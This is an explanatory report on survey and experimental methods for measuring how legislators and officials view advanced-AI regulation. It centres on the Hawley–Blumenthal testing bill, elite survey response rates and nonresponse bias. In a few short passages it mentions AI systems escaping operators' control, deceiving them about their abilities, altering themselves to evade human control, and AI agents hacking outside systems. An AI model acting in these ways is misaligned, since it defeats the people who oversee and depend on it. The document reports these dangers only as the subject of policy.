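# Measuring What Policymakers Think About Advanced AI: Surveys, Experiments and Expert Elicitation

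## What it means to measure a legislator's view of an AI proposal

Lawmakers in the United States and elsewhere are considering rules for advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems and the successors that developers expect to build. The proposals range from mandatory safety tests to a ban on systems that would outperform people at most tasks. Researchers, news organisations and campaigners want to know how policymakers (elected legislators and officials, and the staff who advise them) would respond. They send out questionnaires and run experiments in which different officials read different descriptions of the same proposal. Some ask forecasters how likely a bill is to pass, and others search the public record for speeches, signatures and votes. Most of these methods come from political science and long predate the current debate about AI.

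"Support" for an AI proposal can mean a private opinion, a public statement or a vote. A senator can like an idea in private, praise it on television and vote against it, all in the same month. Before judging whether a study measured support well, readers need to know which kind it was meant to measure.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

U.S. Senator Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) with Senator Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) on 29 September 2025. The bill covers any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The Secretary of Energy would have 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program, and all developers of covered systems would have to take part. They would have to provide their code, training data and model weights (the numbers a system learns in training) on request.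 A developer that did not take part could not release its system, even as open source, and would owe at least $1 million for each day of violation.

Government testers would look for signs that a system might escape its operators' control, deceive them about its abilities or be used as a weapon by a foreign adversary, among other dangers. Within 360 days, the Secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including licensing requirements. The program would also draw up options for controlling superintelligence, which the bill defines as AI that works autonomously for long stretches, matches or exceeds people in most domains and could alter itself to get around human control. The bill mentions nationalisation as one option. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

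The bill bans release by developers who do not take part or who withhold material, but it sets no passing score for the tests. "Mandatory testing before release" is a fair short description, but many respondents would probably picture an exam that a model can fail. Hawley called the bill "pretty modest" in an interview for Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*.

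The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on the day it was introduced. Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a page on an unofficial bill tracker, lists that referral as the latest action. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the two sponsors were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote in mid-September 2026. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends, it will die and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The next Congress convenes in January 2027 with Democratic majorities in both chambers, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

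By autumn 2026, stronger proposals were competing with it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence outright (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026), and a House bill would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026).

### Who decides what in Congress

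Congress has 435 voting representatives in the House and 100 senators. Each member runs a personal office. A representative may employ up to 18 permanent staff, and a senator usually has more. The chief of staff manages the office, and the legislative director oversees its policy work. Legislative assistants each cover a handful of subjects, for which they read bills, meet lobbyists and recommend positions. AI often falls to an assistant who also covers several other subjects. Other staff answer letters, deal with the press or help constituents with federal agencies.

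Only the member votes, and the member also decides whether to cosponsor a bill, or publicly sign on to it, usually on the advice of an aide who has read it more closely. Committees have separate staffs, who work for the chair or for the senior member of the minority party and write much of the legislative text. The chair has great influence over whether a bill gets a committee vote. For S. 2938 in the 119th Congress, the chair was Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican whose own priority, Raw Story reported, was a federal law that overrides state AI laws. The Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House largely control which bills reach the floor. A bill that passes both chambers goes to the president, who may veto it.

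A survey of "Congress" might reach a senator, a chief of staff or a 25-year-old assistant, who know different things and have different powers.

### Five target quantities

Researchers call the exact thing that a study tries to estimate its target quantity. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill offers at least five.

*Private opinion* is what a legislator believes about the bill when saying so would have no consequences. A member of the Commerce Committee might think that giving the Energy Department access to model weights is wise, but tell nobody outside the office. Researchers have no method for observing this opinion directly.

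*Public position* is what the legislator has put on the record. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican on the Commerce Committee, took one in March 2026 by cosponsoring S 2938, as Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) noted. Anyone can check such a position, but it doesn't reveal the motive, which may be conviction, a favour to a colleague or a bid for attention. A politically risky position is better evidence of conviction. Hawley's calls for AI regulation, for example, put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

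*The vote if there were a vote* is the yes or no that a given senator would record if leaders brought a particular text of S. 2938 to the floor on a particular day. A senator who has not yet decided cannot report it, even when answering honestly.

*The effect of a new argument or event* is a change in any of these. For example, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote in the letter that Solender obtained that recent hacking by AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents can do. Testing that claim would require comparing what senators think now with what they would have thought without the incidents. An effect is separate from the level of support. An argument can raise support by ten points and still leave most of the chamber opposed, and a bill can be popular even if no argument changes anyone's mind about it.

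*The chance of passage* is the probability that a chamber passes a bill by a given date, for instance that the Senate passes S. 2938 before the 119th Congress ends. It can be close to zero even though most senators favour the bill, when nobody schedules it for a vote.

### Samples, errors and random assignment

The population is everyone a conclusion is about: all 100 senators, say, or all congressional aides who handle technology. The sample is the part of the population that supplies the data. Sampling error is the difference between the two that arises from the luck of who happened to be drawn. For a random sample of n people from a population of N, of whom a share p favours a bill, the usual 95 percent margin of error is roughly

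1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) × √((N − n)/(N − 1)).

If opinion is evenly split, a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. A random sample of 20 senators has a margin of about 20 points, and a sample of 50 has a margin of about 10. The finite population correction reduces the error as the sample approaches the whole Senate, and if all 100 senators answered, there would be no sampling error.

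Their answers could still mislead because of bias, which is error that pushes results in one direction and does not shrink as the sample grows. Suppose 60 senators favour a bill and 40 oppose it, and a fifth of the supporters but only a tenth of the opponents answer a questionnaire. That gives twelve supporters and four opponents, so measured support is 75 percent instead of 60. The result would be the same in a population ten times as large with the same response rates. The margin of error does not account for this bias, because its formula assumes a random sample.

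An experimenter can randomly assign the people who agreed to take part to read different versions of a text. Half might read a plain summary of S. 2938, and the rest the same summary plus a sentence about AI hacking incidents. Because the assignment is random, the groups differ on average only in what they read, so the gap between their answers estimates the effect of the extra sentence. Small groups make this estimate imprecise. With 50 aides in each group, a 15-point gap in support, such as 60 percent against 45 percent, has a margin of error of about 19 points, so chance could account for all of it.

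Thomas (2022), in *The Advent of Survey Experiments in Politics and International Relations*, describes the survey experiment as an attempt to estimate cause and effect while also getting a result that holds for a wider population. Random assignment secures only the causal estimate, and whether the result holds more widely depends on how the participants ended up in the sample.

### Why polling officials differs from polling the public

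Political scientists call legislators and other powerful respondents "elites". Surveys and experiments on elites multiplied in the 2010s, faster than researchers agreed on how to judge their quality. Researchers also disagree about who counts as an elite. Dietrich, Hardt and Swedlund (2021), in *Elite Experiments*, reserve the term for core decision-makers who hold top positions, rank highest in their branch of authority and exercise significant influence over social and political change. This definition includes a senator but probably excludes a legislative assistant, even though the assistant may be the person who fills in the questionnaire.

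The most obvious difficulty is that there are few legislators. Walgrave and Joly (2018) point out that researchers can in effect buy survey respondents from polling companies, which keep large panels of willing citizens, but that no such panels exist for political elites. A pollster who dislikes a sample of the public can easily draw another, but the Senate has only 100 members to draw from. Small numbers also threaten anonymity, since a table of answers by party, region and committee might have only one senator in a cell. Dietrich and colleagues doubt that fully random sampling of elites is possible, and recommend a mix of cold calls, personal networks and introductions, checked against the known limits of the population. Researchers can contact a whole group if they can list its members, as Hardt did with all 28 national delegations to NATO's main decision-making body. This is harder with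 congressional aides, who change jobs often.

A request to a senator first reaches a gatekeeper, such as a scheduler or an aide, who can decline it or answer it. Officials who see the request may suspect the researcher's motives or fear exposure, and many may not accept payment. One asked Dietrich and colleagues, "if I participate, what can you do for me?" As a result, response rates vary widely.

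Legislators also have more reason than ordinary citizens to guard their answers about AI, because an opponent could use them in an advertisement. Dietrich and colleagues warn that officials who are asked directly may give the politically correct answer. They see experiments as a partial remedy, because researchers can study how officials decide without asking about a sensitive current matter. Experiments help less when they concern a pending bill, since legislators can easily guess which answers would look bad in print.

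Polling the public would be much easier, but elite opinion often differs from public opinion by amounts that are hard to predict. In a Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek, 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. Legislators can learn something about their voters from that figure, but it does not show which guardrails a senator would accept.

### From a survey to a law

A headline might report that 65 percent of congressional respondents back mandatory testing of advanced AI and conclude that Congress is ready to pass a testing law. Drawing that conclusion from the figure requires five premises.

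1. Those who answer resemble those who do not.
2. Their answers reflect their views.
3. The proposal in the question resembles the real one.
4. Legislators' views guide their votes.
5. Votes decide the outcome.

Officials who already worry about AI have more reason to open a survey about it, so respondents may not be representative of all officials. Whether their answers reflect their views depends on who is listening and whether they had a view before being asked. Someone who has never thought about computing thresholds will often choose an answer anyway.

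Whether a survey question matches the bill gets less attention than it deserves. Bills combine provisions that a legislator may view differently. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators in September 2026 had a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws. A question about the blocking power alone would miss senators who like that power but would not give up state laws to get it, and senators who dislike it but would accept it to get the override. Labels can also be ambiguous. The "kill switch" in the bill that Baeza Garcia covered is a government power to shut models down, whereas Solender used the phrase for a requirement that companies build in a switch that a person can operate. A respondent who supports a "kill switch" could mean either.

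Party leaders, voters, donors and the other provisions in a legislative package all influence a vote, and a legislator's own view of AI may matter little by comparison. Party alone predicts the vote on many issues, but it was less predictive on AI in 2026. Touchberry (2026) wrote in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* that lawmakers were "all over the map" even within their own parties. A survey can therefore add more information about AI than about issues where party predicts the vote, though the divisions may also mean that many positions are not yet firm.

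Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so a bill with 55 sincere supporters fails. The position of the 60th most supportive senator therefore matters most, and average support can rise a good deal without that senator's position changing. Often there is no roll-call vote, which would record each legislator's position by name. Talks can stall before there is a bipartisan bill to vote on, as Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. The Senate also passes many bills by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can stop. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) describes how an objection blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat.

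These failures can bias a survey figure in either direction. Worried respondents inflate support, while legislators who would follow their leaders into a yes vote may report doubts today, so no fixed discount can correct the figure. How many of the premises a study needs depends on what it is trying to measure. A study of private opinion alone can ignore how votes come about, but the headline about a testing law needs all five premises. A forecaster can estimate the chance of passage directly, without a survey, but the estimate then depends on how well the forecaster understands Congress.

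## What officials say about AI when asked directly

The most direct way to find out what officials think about AI is to send them a questionnaire. Researchers and polling companies have surveyed state legislators, local officials and British MPs. The results range from near-unanimous support for managing AI to an even split over formal regulation, partly because the surveys asked different questions.

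### Four surveys and their dates

Most of the data predate the systems that legislators are now arguing about. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) analysed a survey they began in December 2021, about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They emailed 7,355 state legislators and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2 percent. The questionnaire took three to five minutes, and staff could fill it in for a legislator. Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample, compared with 54 percent of all state legislators.

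*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 local elected officials in spring 2022 and another 504 in May and June 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. CivicPulse, a non-profit that polls state and local officials, drew random samples from counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. Because each wave had its own sample, the study can show that opinion shifted among local officials as a group, but not whether any individual official changed their mind.

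YouGov surveyed 108 British MPs online between 3 and 31 May 2023 for Appraise, a network for people who work in AI policy and advocacy. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) describes the respondents as representative of the House of Commons. If they were a random sample of the 650 MPs, a result near 50 percent would have a margin of error of about 9 points.

The newest of the four polls is the Gongwer-Werth Legislative Opinion Poll, a recurring anonymous survey. On 2 March 2026, 40 of the 132 members of the Ohio General Assembly answered six questions in it. Axios published the results by party in *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it*. The percentages are consistent with 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, so one person's answer would change the Republican figure by four percentage points or the Democratic figure by almost seven.

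### From 96 percent to 45 percent

In a survey by Jacobson and colleagues, 96 percent of the state legislators who responded supported the careful management of AI, while 45 percent supported a law requiring companies to perform risk assessments for certain AI products. Such a law was still the second most popular of the ten kinds of legislation in the survey, after data privacy.

| Position | How respondents answered | All | Democrats | Republicans |
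|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI should be carefully managed | Five-point scale from disagree to agree | 96% | not reported | not reported |
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | Choice of two statements | 73% | 76% | 70% |
| Start regulating AI now | Choice of two statements | 65% | no significant gap | no significant gap |
| Support a data privacy law | Ticks on a list | 64% | 70% | 61% |
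| Governments need to regulate AI formally | Choice of three statements | just under half (calculated) | 67% | 38% |
| Support a law requiring risk assessments | Ticks on a list | 45% | no significant gap | no significant gap |

Few people would disagree that AI should be managed carefully, and the statement doesn't specify who would manage it, how, or at whose expense. In September 2026 the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that "AI is serious" and has to be developed safely, and then called on the AI companies to regulate themselves. NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported his remarks alongside those of Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, who wanted "decisive congressional action immediately". Both could answer "strongly agree" to a question about careful management. A question about mandatory risk assessments would be much more likely to reveal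 their differences, because it specifies what would be required and which companies would have to do it.

But the answer format changed along with the content. Agree-disagree scales are open to agreement bias, the tendency of some respondents to agree with a statement whatever it says. Suppose a tenth of respondents agree with anything they read, and half of the rest favour a proposal. The survey will show 55 percent support. If the statement were reworded to call the proposal a bad idea, the survey would show 55 percent opposition. Pollsters can check for this by giving half the sample the reversed statement, but Jacobson and colleagues gave everyone the same version of the management item.

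The list of laws probably had the opposite effect, lowering measured support. Respondents were asked to select every type of legislation they "would support or like to see introduced" in their state. A blank box might mean opposition, but also indifference, ignorance or haste. A legislator who ticked only privacy and deepfakes before moving on might well have said yes to a separate question about risk assessments. The 45 percent is therefore closer to a minimum, and the 96 percent closer to a maximum.

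Comparing items that share a format removes part of this problem. On the list of laws, privacy received 19 points more support than risk assessments, and the format cannot explain that gap. Support also falls across the questions that made respondents choose between statements. Sixty-five percent preferred to start regulating now, but given the party mix of the sample, just under half chose formal government regulation when a milder alternative was available. So at least about one respondent in six wanted to "start regulating" AI without regulating it formally. These legislators probably took "regulating" to include guidance, monitoring or incentives.

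Specific proposals can get more support than regulation in general. Hatz and colleagues measured both on a five-point agreement scale. Across both waves, 64 percent of local officials agreed that the government should regulate AI, while 80 percent supported stricter data privacy rules, 76 percent supported retraining for workers at risk from automation, and 52 percent supported bias audits of AI used in hiring. Privacy and retraining are familiar causes that many officials would support without any mention of AI. A specific proposal seems to lose support when it introduces a drawback or an opponent that the general question left out.

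### Choices, definitions and question order

A forced choice between two statements avoids agreement bias, since there is no single statement to agree with, but it creates another problem when each statement joins a position to a reason. In the state survey, the alternative to regulating now was that it is too soon to regulate because "we don't know enough about it yet". A legislator who thought that people knew enough about AI and that it needed no regulation had no good answer. In the question about ethics, one option was that the risks "will not be too difficult to address". That is a confident claim to endorse about an unfamiliar technology, so it is not surprising that 73 percent chose the other statement.

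Adding a middle answer can change the result as much as rewording the outer ones. The survey's question about formal regulation had three answers: companies regulate themselves with little oversight, governments monitor and provide incentives without formal rules, or governments regulate formally. Among Republicans, 53 percent chose the middle answer, 38 percent chose formal regulation and 8 percent chose self-regulation. Without the middle answer, most Republicans would have had to choose a different one, and nobody can tell from these data which they would have chosen. Favourable adjectives also attract respondents. The word "reasonable" may have done so in the poll of congressional aides, where 57 percent supported a "reasonable combination" of federal and state rules, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State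 Hybrid* (2026).

The definition of "AI" that a survey supplies can also decide what respondents have in mind. Jacobson and colleagues defined AI as computer systems that do tasks which usually require human intelligence, such as identifying people in photographs, diagnosing skin cancer, blocking spam email, running warehouses and predicting what people will buy online. This was a sensible description in 2021. But somebody who reads it and then agrees that AI needs careful management is thinking about spam filters and facial recognition, and might answer differently about a system that can break into computer networks by itself.

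The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. Legislators were asked about careful management, ethical risks and human rights before they were asked about regulation. By then they had several reasons to regulate fresh in their minds, and some had already said that the risks were serious. Randomizing the order could measure this effect, which may be small, but Jacobson and colleagues did not do so.

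### What changed after ChatGPT

Hatz and colleagues found that the share of local officials who agreed that "AI should be regulated by the government" rose from 56 percent in 2022 to 74 percent in 2023. Agreement rose from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats. The wording stayed the same, and the sampling error on the overall rise is only about 6 points either way, so neither is likely to explain it. ChatGPT is an obvious possible cause, but Hatz and colleagues note that other things also happened between the two surveys and that the samples may have differed in ways their data do not capture.

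There was no statistically significant change in support for any of the specific policies. However, each respondent saw only five of the fifteen policy items, chosen at random, so only about a third of the sample answered any one of them, which makes a real change harder to detect. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that officials warmed to the idea of regulation without warming to any actual rule. If they did, that would be a serious reason not to treat general support as a forecast.

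Across the two waves, 72 percent of respondents supported regulation to ensure that "deployed AI systems are safe, robust, and fair". Using a statistical model, Hatz and colleagues estimate that support for this rule rose between 2022 and 2023 by 0.11 points on a five-point scale among Democrats (95 percent confidence interval -0.14 to 0.37) and by about 0.33 points among Republicans. They estimate that support for government regulation in general rose by 0.37 points among Democrats and about 0.66 among Republicans. Support for the specific rule may therefore have risen half as much as support for regulation in general, or not at all.

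Even the 2023 figures are more than three years old, and the jump within a single year shows how quickly such numbers can go out of date. They are weak evidence of the level of support in late 2026, after AI agents have broken into outside systems and Congress has begun to argue over bans and shutdown powers.

### Undecided officials and unformed opinions

Many officials say they don't know enough about AI. Among the local officials, 52 percent felt inadequately informed to make decisions about it, and 30 percent felt adequately informed. Most also thought it unlikely that their local government would have to make such decisions in the next few years. Appraise reported that 44 percent of British MPs were optimistic about AI, but only 23 percent felt they understood its implications for citizens and society. *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender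 and Kight, 2026) relayed the complaint that politicians cannot grasp how rapidly AI is changing unless they use it. But using AI may not resolve this uncertainty, since most of the Ohio legislators who responded use it in their legislative work and large shares of them were still undecided about policy.

Officials asked about something they have never considered form an opinion on the spot from whatever comes to mind, such as a recent headline, their party's general attitude to regulation or a phrase in the question. Their answers can be sincere, but they are sensitive to small changes in wording, and the same person may answer differently a month later. For a legislator, such an answer is more like a starting point than a settled position. Pollsters can find unformed opinions by asking respondents how much they have thought about the subject, or by asking the same people the same question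 twice. The published results from these four surveys include no repeat interviews of that kind.

A simpler safeguard is an "undecided" option. The Ohio poll had one, and 38 percent chose it when asked whether government should make more use of AI. On who should regulate AI, 73 percent of Democrats said the federal government, 7 percent said the states and 20 percent were undecided. Among Republicans, 28 percent favored federal regulation, 40 percent state regulation and 8 percent none, while 24 percent were undecided. Excluding undecided respondents raises Democratic support for federal regulation to 92 percent and makes state regulation the majority choice among Republicans, at 53 percent, or 10 of 19 people. Even the firm answers are ambiguous, since a legislator who wants AI "regulated at the federal level" may want strict federal rules or a light federal law that overrides the states.

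When a report leaves out the undecided share, readers can easily mistake a lack of agreement for disagreement. UKTN's *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* reported that 6 percent of MPs thought existing regulators had the skills to handle AI, with almost no difference between Conservatives (7 percent) and Labour (6 percent). The other 94 percent include MPs who think regulators lack those skills and MPs who are undecided. Those who think regulators lack the skills might vote for a new regulator, while the undecided might follow the party whip.

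Researchers who do record "don't know" answers must decide how to count them. In their main analysis, Hatz and colleagues scored these answers as zero, the midpoint of the scale, which treats not knowing as expecting no effect. With this scoring, officials' expectations about the effects of AI on jobs, the economy and everyday life did not change significantly between 2022 and 2023. When the researchers instead treated "don't know" as missing data and filled it in statistically from the other answers, the number of statistically significant results rose from 33 to 54. Some of the new results showed that officials in 2023 were more pessimistic about jobs, quality of life, the US economy and US democracy, and expected more misinformation.

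Whether local officials became more pessimistic about AI after ChatGPT's release thus depends partly on how one counts those who said they didn't know. Answers to a separate question suggest they did become more pessimistic. In 2022, 37 percent expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States up to 2100, and 35 percent expected a negative one. A year later, the figures were 22 and 55 percent.

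It is unclear whether officials could answer "don't know" when asked if the government should regulate AI at all. Hatz and colleagues write that respondents did not have that option, but also report that 19 percent chose it. Those 19 percent were probably neutral. Either way, roughly one official in five had no firm view on the question.

### Few questions about advanced AI

These surveys contain almost nothing on how officials would respond to licensing, testing before release or a ban on superintelligence. Jacobson and colleagues asked officials about laws on facial recognition, social media content, deepfakes, privacy, algorithms in hiring and college admissions, research funding, skilled workers, government expertise and risk assessments for "certain AI products". A company's risk assessment of its own product is much weaker than the government testing in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. The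 question that comes closest to catastrophic danger is about autonomous weapons and mentions a possible "reckless arms race".

The MPs answered questions about jobs, fairness, the speed of developments, and applications such as online safety and financial scoring. In the most widely reported answers, 67 percent of the MPs were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content, according to Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do — And Not Do?* The Ohio questions that Axios described were about legislators' own use of AI, government operations, schoolwork and which level of government should regulate AI.

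In the survey of local officials, the item about "safe, robust, and fair" systems comes closest to current proposals, but it asks about three aims at once, so a Republican who favours safety rules but distrusts fairness rules has to give one answer for both. It applies as much to software that sorts job applications as to the most capable general-purpose models. It also asks whether a policy would benefit the country between 2025 and 2050, which is easier to agree with than a specific bill with a specific cost. The 72 percent figure therefore doesn't measure support for mandatory testing of advanced AI, which the survey didn't ask these officials about.

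### Where the parties divide

Broad and dated questions can still show which subjects divide the parties. If loose wording inflates support by the same amount among Democrats and Republicans, the gap between them doesn't change. The state survey is useful for this because it described five uses of AI in the same format, with an argument for and against each, and offered the same four answers. These are the shares of legislators who thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

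| Use of AI | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Police predictions of where crime will occur | 51% | 18% |
| Product, news and content recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Automation of work | 30% | 18% |
| Self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |

The parties differed by more than 30 points on weapons and policing, and hardly at all on cars and recommendations. With roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, each gap has a margin of error of around 17 points. The gaps on weapons and policing are too large to be due to chance alone, but the 12-point gap on automation could easily be. A sample this small could also miss a real difference of 10 or 15 points, so a small gap is weak evidence of bipartisan agreement.

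Party attitudes to the police and the military probably explain more of this pattern than attitudes to AI do. The question on policing also included critics' claim that such systems increase arrests in minority neighbourhoods, which may have reminded respondents of an old dispute about race. A question about errors in crime forecasts might have divided the parties less.

The results of the local survey fit this pattern. Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations about most effects of AI but disagreed about what to do. In Hatz and colleagues' model, the parties in 2022 were about 1.7 points apart on universal basic income, on a five-point scale, and about 0.6 points apart on rules for safe, robust and fair AI. The difference on data privacy was not statistically significant. The parties disagreed most about policies that would have divided them even without any mention of AI.

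Some of the variation in state legislators' answers about AI had little to do with party. Jacobson and colleagues analyzed responses from the 91 legislators who had answered all twelve selected questions. They used principal component analysis, which reduces many related answers to a few underlying dimensions. The main dimension, which accounted for 54 percent of the variation, ran from enthusiasm for innovation to concern about ethics and regulation. Party was not a prominent part of that dimension and mattered mainly on a weaker one, which accounted for 21 percent.

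These patterns date from before ChatGPT, and the parties may have taken new positions on advanced AI since then. But they suggest which parts of a current bill to ask about separately. In the state survey, support for required risk assessments did not differ significantly by party, but Republicans were about 31 points less likely than Democrats to support more government capacity and expertise in AI. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require risky systems to be evaluated and would create a new federal program to evaluate them, so a poll that described only the evaluation could miss the provision most likely to lose Republican votes.

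## Who answers, and what the missing officials do to the result

Jacobson and colleagues found that 65 percent of the state legislators who answered their survey wanted to start regulating AI now, but more than 7,200 others they wrote to never replied. Whether 65 percent is a good estimate for all state legislators depends mostly on what those others think. Surveys of congressional staff have much the same problem.

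### From a directory to a sample

Researchers can list legislators easily because legislatures publish their members' names and email addresses, but aides are harder to find. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2018), Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes used the Leadership Directories database to identify the chief of staff and legislative director in every House and Senate office as of July 2016. If nobody held those titles, they chose whoever appeared to be the top policy aide. They emailed the aides three times in two weeks, and 101 aides from 91 offices answered.

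People drop out at every later step. Some never get the invitation. When Fisher and Herrick (2012) surveyed state legislators for *Old versus New* just after the November 2008 elections, many departing members' addresses had stopped working. Some offices forbid surveys altogether. Many aides wrote to Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues that such a policy kept them from taking part, though others made an exception because the study was academic and confidential. A company or campaign group asking about an AI bill would probably get fewer exceptions. Some people start a questionnaire but skip parts of it, as at least 38 of the 129 respondents to the state survey did.

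Aides can block even a survey that legislators have voted for. New Jersey passed a law ordering a count of its officials by gender, race and ethnicity, with 109 of the 120 state legislators in favour. In *So You Want to Survey a State Legislator?*, Morgan, Roman and colleagues (2023) report sending a five-minute questionnaire to the 120 people who held seats in 2022, including some who had voted for the law. After two emails, 24 percent had responded. The team then phoned the offices, learned that legislators seldom read their official email, and asked aides to pass the questionnaire on, which raised the response rate to 55 percent. The first aides they reached were reluctant, so the callers began stressing that the survey contained no political or policy questions, which researchers asking officials about a ban on superintelligence could not say.

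*Conducting quantitative studies with the participation of political elites* (Vis and Stolwijk, 2021) reports advice from 23 experienced researchers on persuading politicians to take part. Many advised having a well-known professor make the first approach, finding a mutual acquaintance and following up repeatedly. One needed up to six contacts to get an appointment. Several start with a party leader or the speaker of the chamber, which can give them access to many politicians at once, though a refusal can lose them a whole party.

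Personal contact may raise the response rate but narrow the sample, because an AI policy researcher's acquaintances in Congress probably already work on AI policy. Some of the experts favoured a standing global panel of politicians who would answer one combined survey once or twice a year. Politicians would get fewer requests, but the panel's members would still be volunteers, who would select themselves when they joined instead of when they opened a particular survey.

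### Response rates from 2 to 55 percent

Congressional staff rarely answer surveys, even about their own working conditions. Selin and Brant invited over 12,000 personal and committee staff in the 2017–18 Congress and received 525 responses (*Staff have the skills to assist Congress, but they need more resources*). The Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that advises congressional offices, invited about 2,723 mostly senior staff in 2023, and 138 took part (Goldschmidt, 2024, *State of the Congress 2024*).

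| Survey | Population | Contact | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobson and colleagues | State legislators | Email | about 2% |
| Selin and Brant | Congressional staff of all ranks | Not stated | just over 4% |
| Goldschmidt | Senior congressional staff | Email | 5% |
| Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues | Chiefs of staff and legislative directors | Email | 9.6% |
| Fisher and Herrick | State legislators in 26 states | Email | 11.5% |
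| Fisher and Herrick | State legislators in 26 states | Post | 31.9% |
| Morgan and colleagues | New Jersey legislators | Email, then phone | 55% |

Even these rates can overstate how many people a published percentage covers. The Congressional Management Foundation removed "neutral" and "don't know" answers before calculating its percentages, so each one is based on between 97 and 138 people. If 58 of 97 people with an opinion agreed with a statement, the report would show 60 percent agreement, although only 42 percent of all 138 participants agreed.

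The surveys in the table differ in subject, sponsor, year and population, so the table cannot show why some had higher response rates than others. To try to separate the causes, Vis and Stolwijk collected 342 surveys of politicians from eight long-running projects, covering 58 countries from 1987 to 2017, and used a statistical model to adjust for differences between countries and projects. Face-to-face surveys had the highest response rates. Rates were 14 percentage points lower for surveys that used both paper and online questionnaires, 21 points lower for those mainly on paper, and 23 points lower for those mainly online.

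Response rates also varied by type of official. Compared with members of the European Parliament, rates were 18 points higher among candidates for national parliaments and 16 points higher among local and regional politicians, but not significantly different among members of national parliaments. Vis and Stolwijk found lasting differences between countries but no simple pattern in them. Response rates did not fall over the three decades. None of the eight projects focused on the US Congress, so these results are a better guide to what raises response rates than to the rate to expect in Washington.

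The researchers in those projects also chose their own methods, sometimes in reaction to a poor response. Ten surveys that mixed several kinds of contact had response rates 29 percentage points below those of the face-to-face surveys. Researchers probably turned to phone calls and visits after few people had answered, and the calls and visits themselves are unlikely to have put politicians off.

Fisher and Herrick avoided this problem with an experiment. They assigned alternate names on each state's list of legislators to a paper or an internet version of the same questionnaire. The paper version got almost three times the response. Vis and Stolwijk found no significant difference between paper and online surveys, so paper's advantage may be specific to American state legislators, or to 2008.

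### What the 65 percent could hide

Nonresponse bias is the error that arises because those who answer differ from those who do not. If f is the share of the population that answers,

bias = (1 − f) × (support among respondents − support among non-respondents).

This follows because support in the whole population is the average of support in the two groups, weighted by their sizes. In the state survey, f is 129/7,355, or 0.0175. Suppose 45 percent of the legislators who did not answer wanted to start regulating AI. The bias is then 0.98 × 20, or almost 20 points, and true support is about 45 percent. If 80 percent of legislators had answered, the same difference between the groups would have produced a bias of 4 points.

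The ordinary margin of error on the 65 percent is about 8 points, which gives a range of 57 to 73 percent. But that calculation treats the 129 respondents as a random sample of all state legislators. Without any assumption about the legislators who did not answer, we know only that about 84 of the 7,355 wanted to start now and about 45 did not. True support could then be anywhere from 1 percent, if everyone else disagreed, to 99 percent, if everyone else agreed.

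Nobody believes that all or none of the non-respondents agree, but any narrower range requires an assumption about how many do. If we suppose that between 40 and 80 percent of them agree, the range for all legislators is also 40 to 80 percent, to the nearest percentage point, so the survey adds almost nothing to the assumption.

A smaller survey with a higher response rate would do much better. Suppose a researcher picked 100 state legislators at random, spent the whole budget on reaching them, and got answers from 70, of whom 46 wanted to start regulating now. Support among respondents would again be about 65 percent, but support among all 100 would lie between 46 and 76 percent. Sampling error would widen that range by several points at each end, but the range would still be far narrower than 1 to 99.

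### A small correlation and a large error

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, expresses the same error in terms of the link between opinion and the decision to answer:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation, across the whole population, between answering the survey and holding the opinion. It is zero if supporters and opponents are equally likely to answer, and positive if supporters are more likely to. The second term depends only on the share of the population that answers. The third, σ (sigma), is the standard deviation of opinion in the population, which for a yes-or-no question is √(p(1 − p)), where p is true support. The equation is exact whatever people's reasons for answering, but it assumes they reported their views truthfully.

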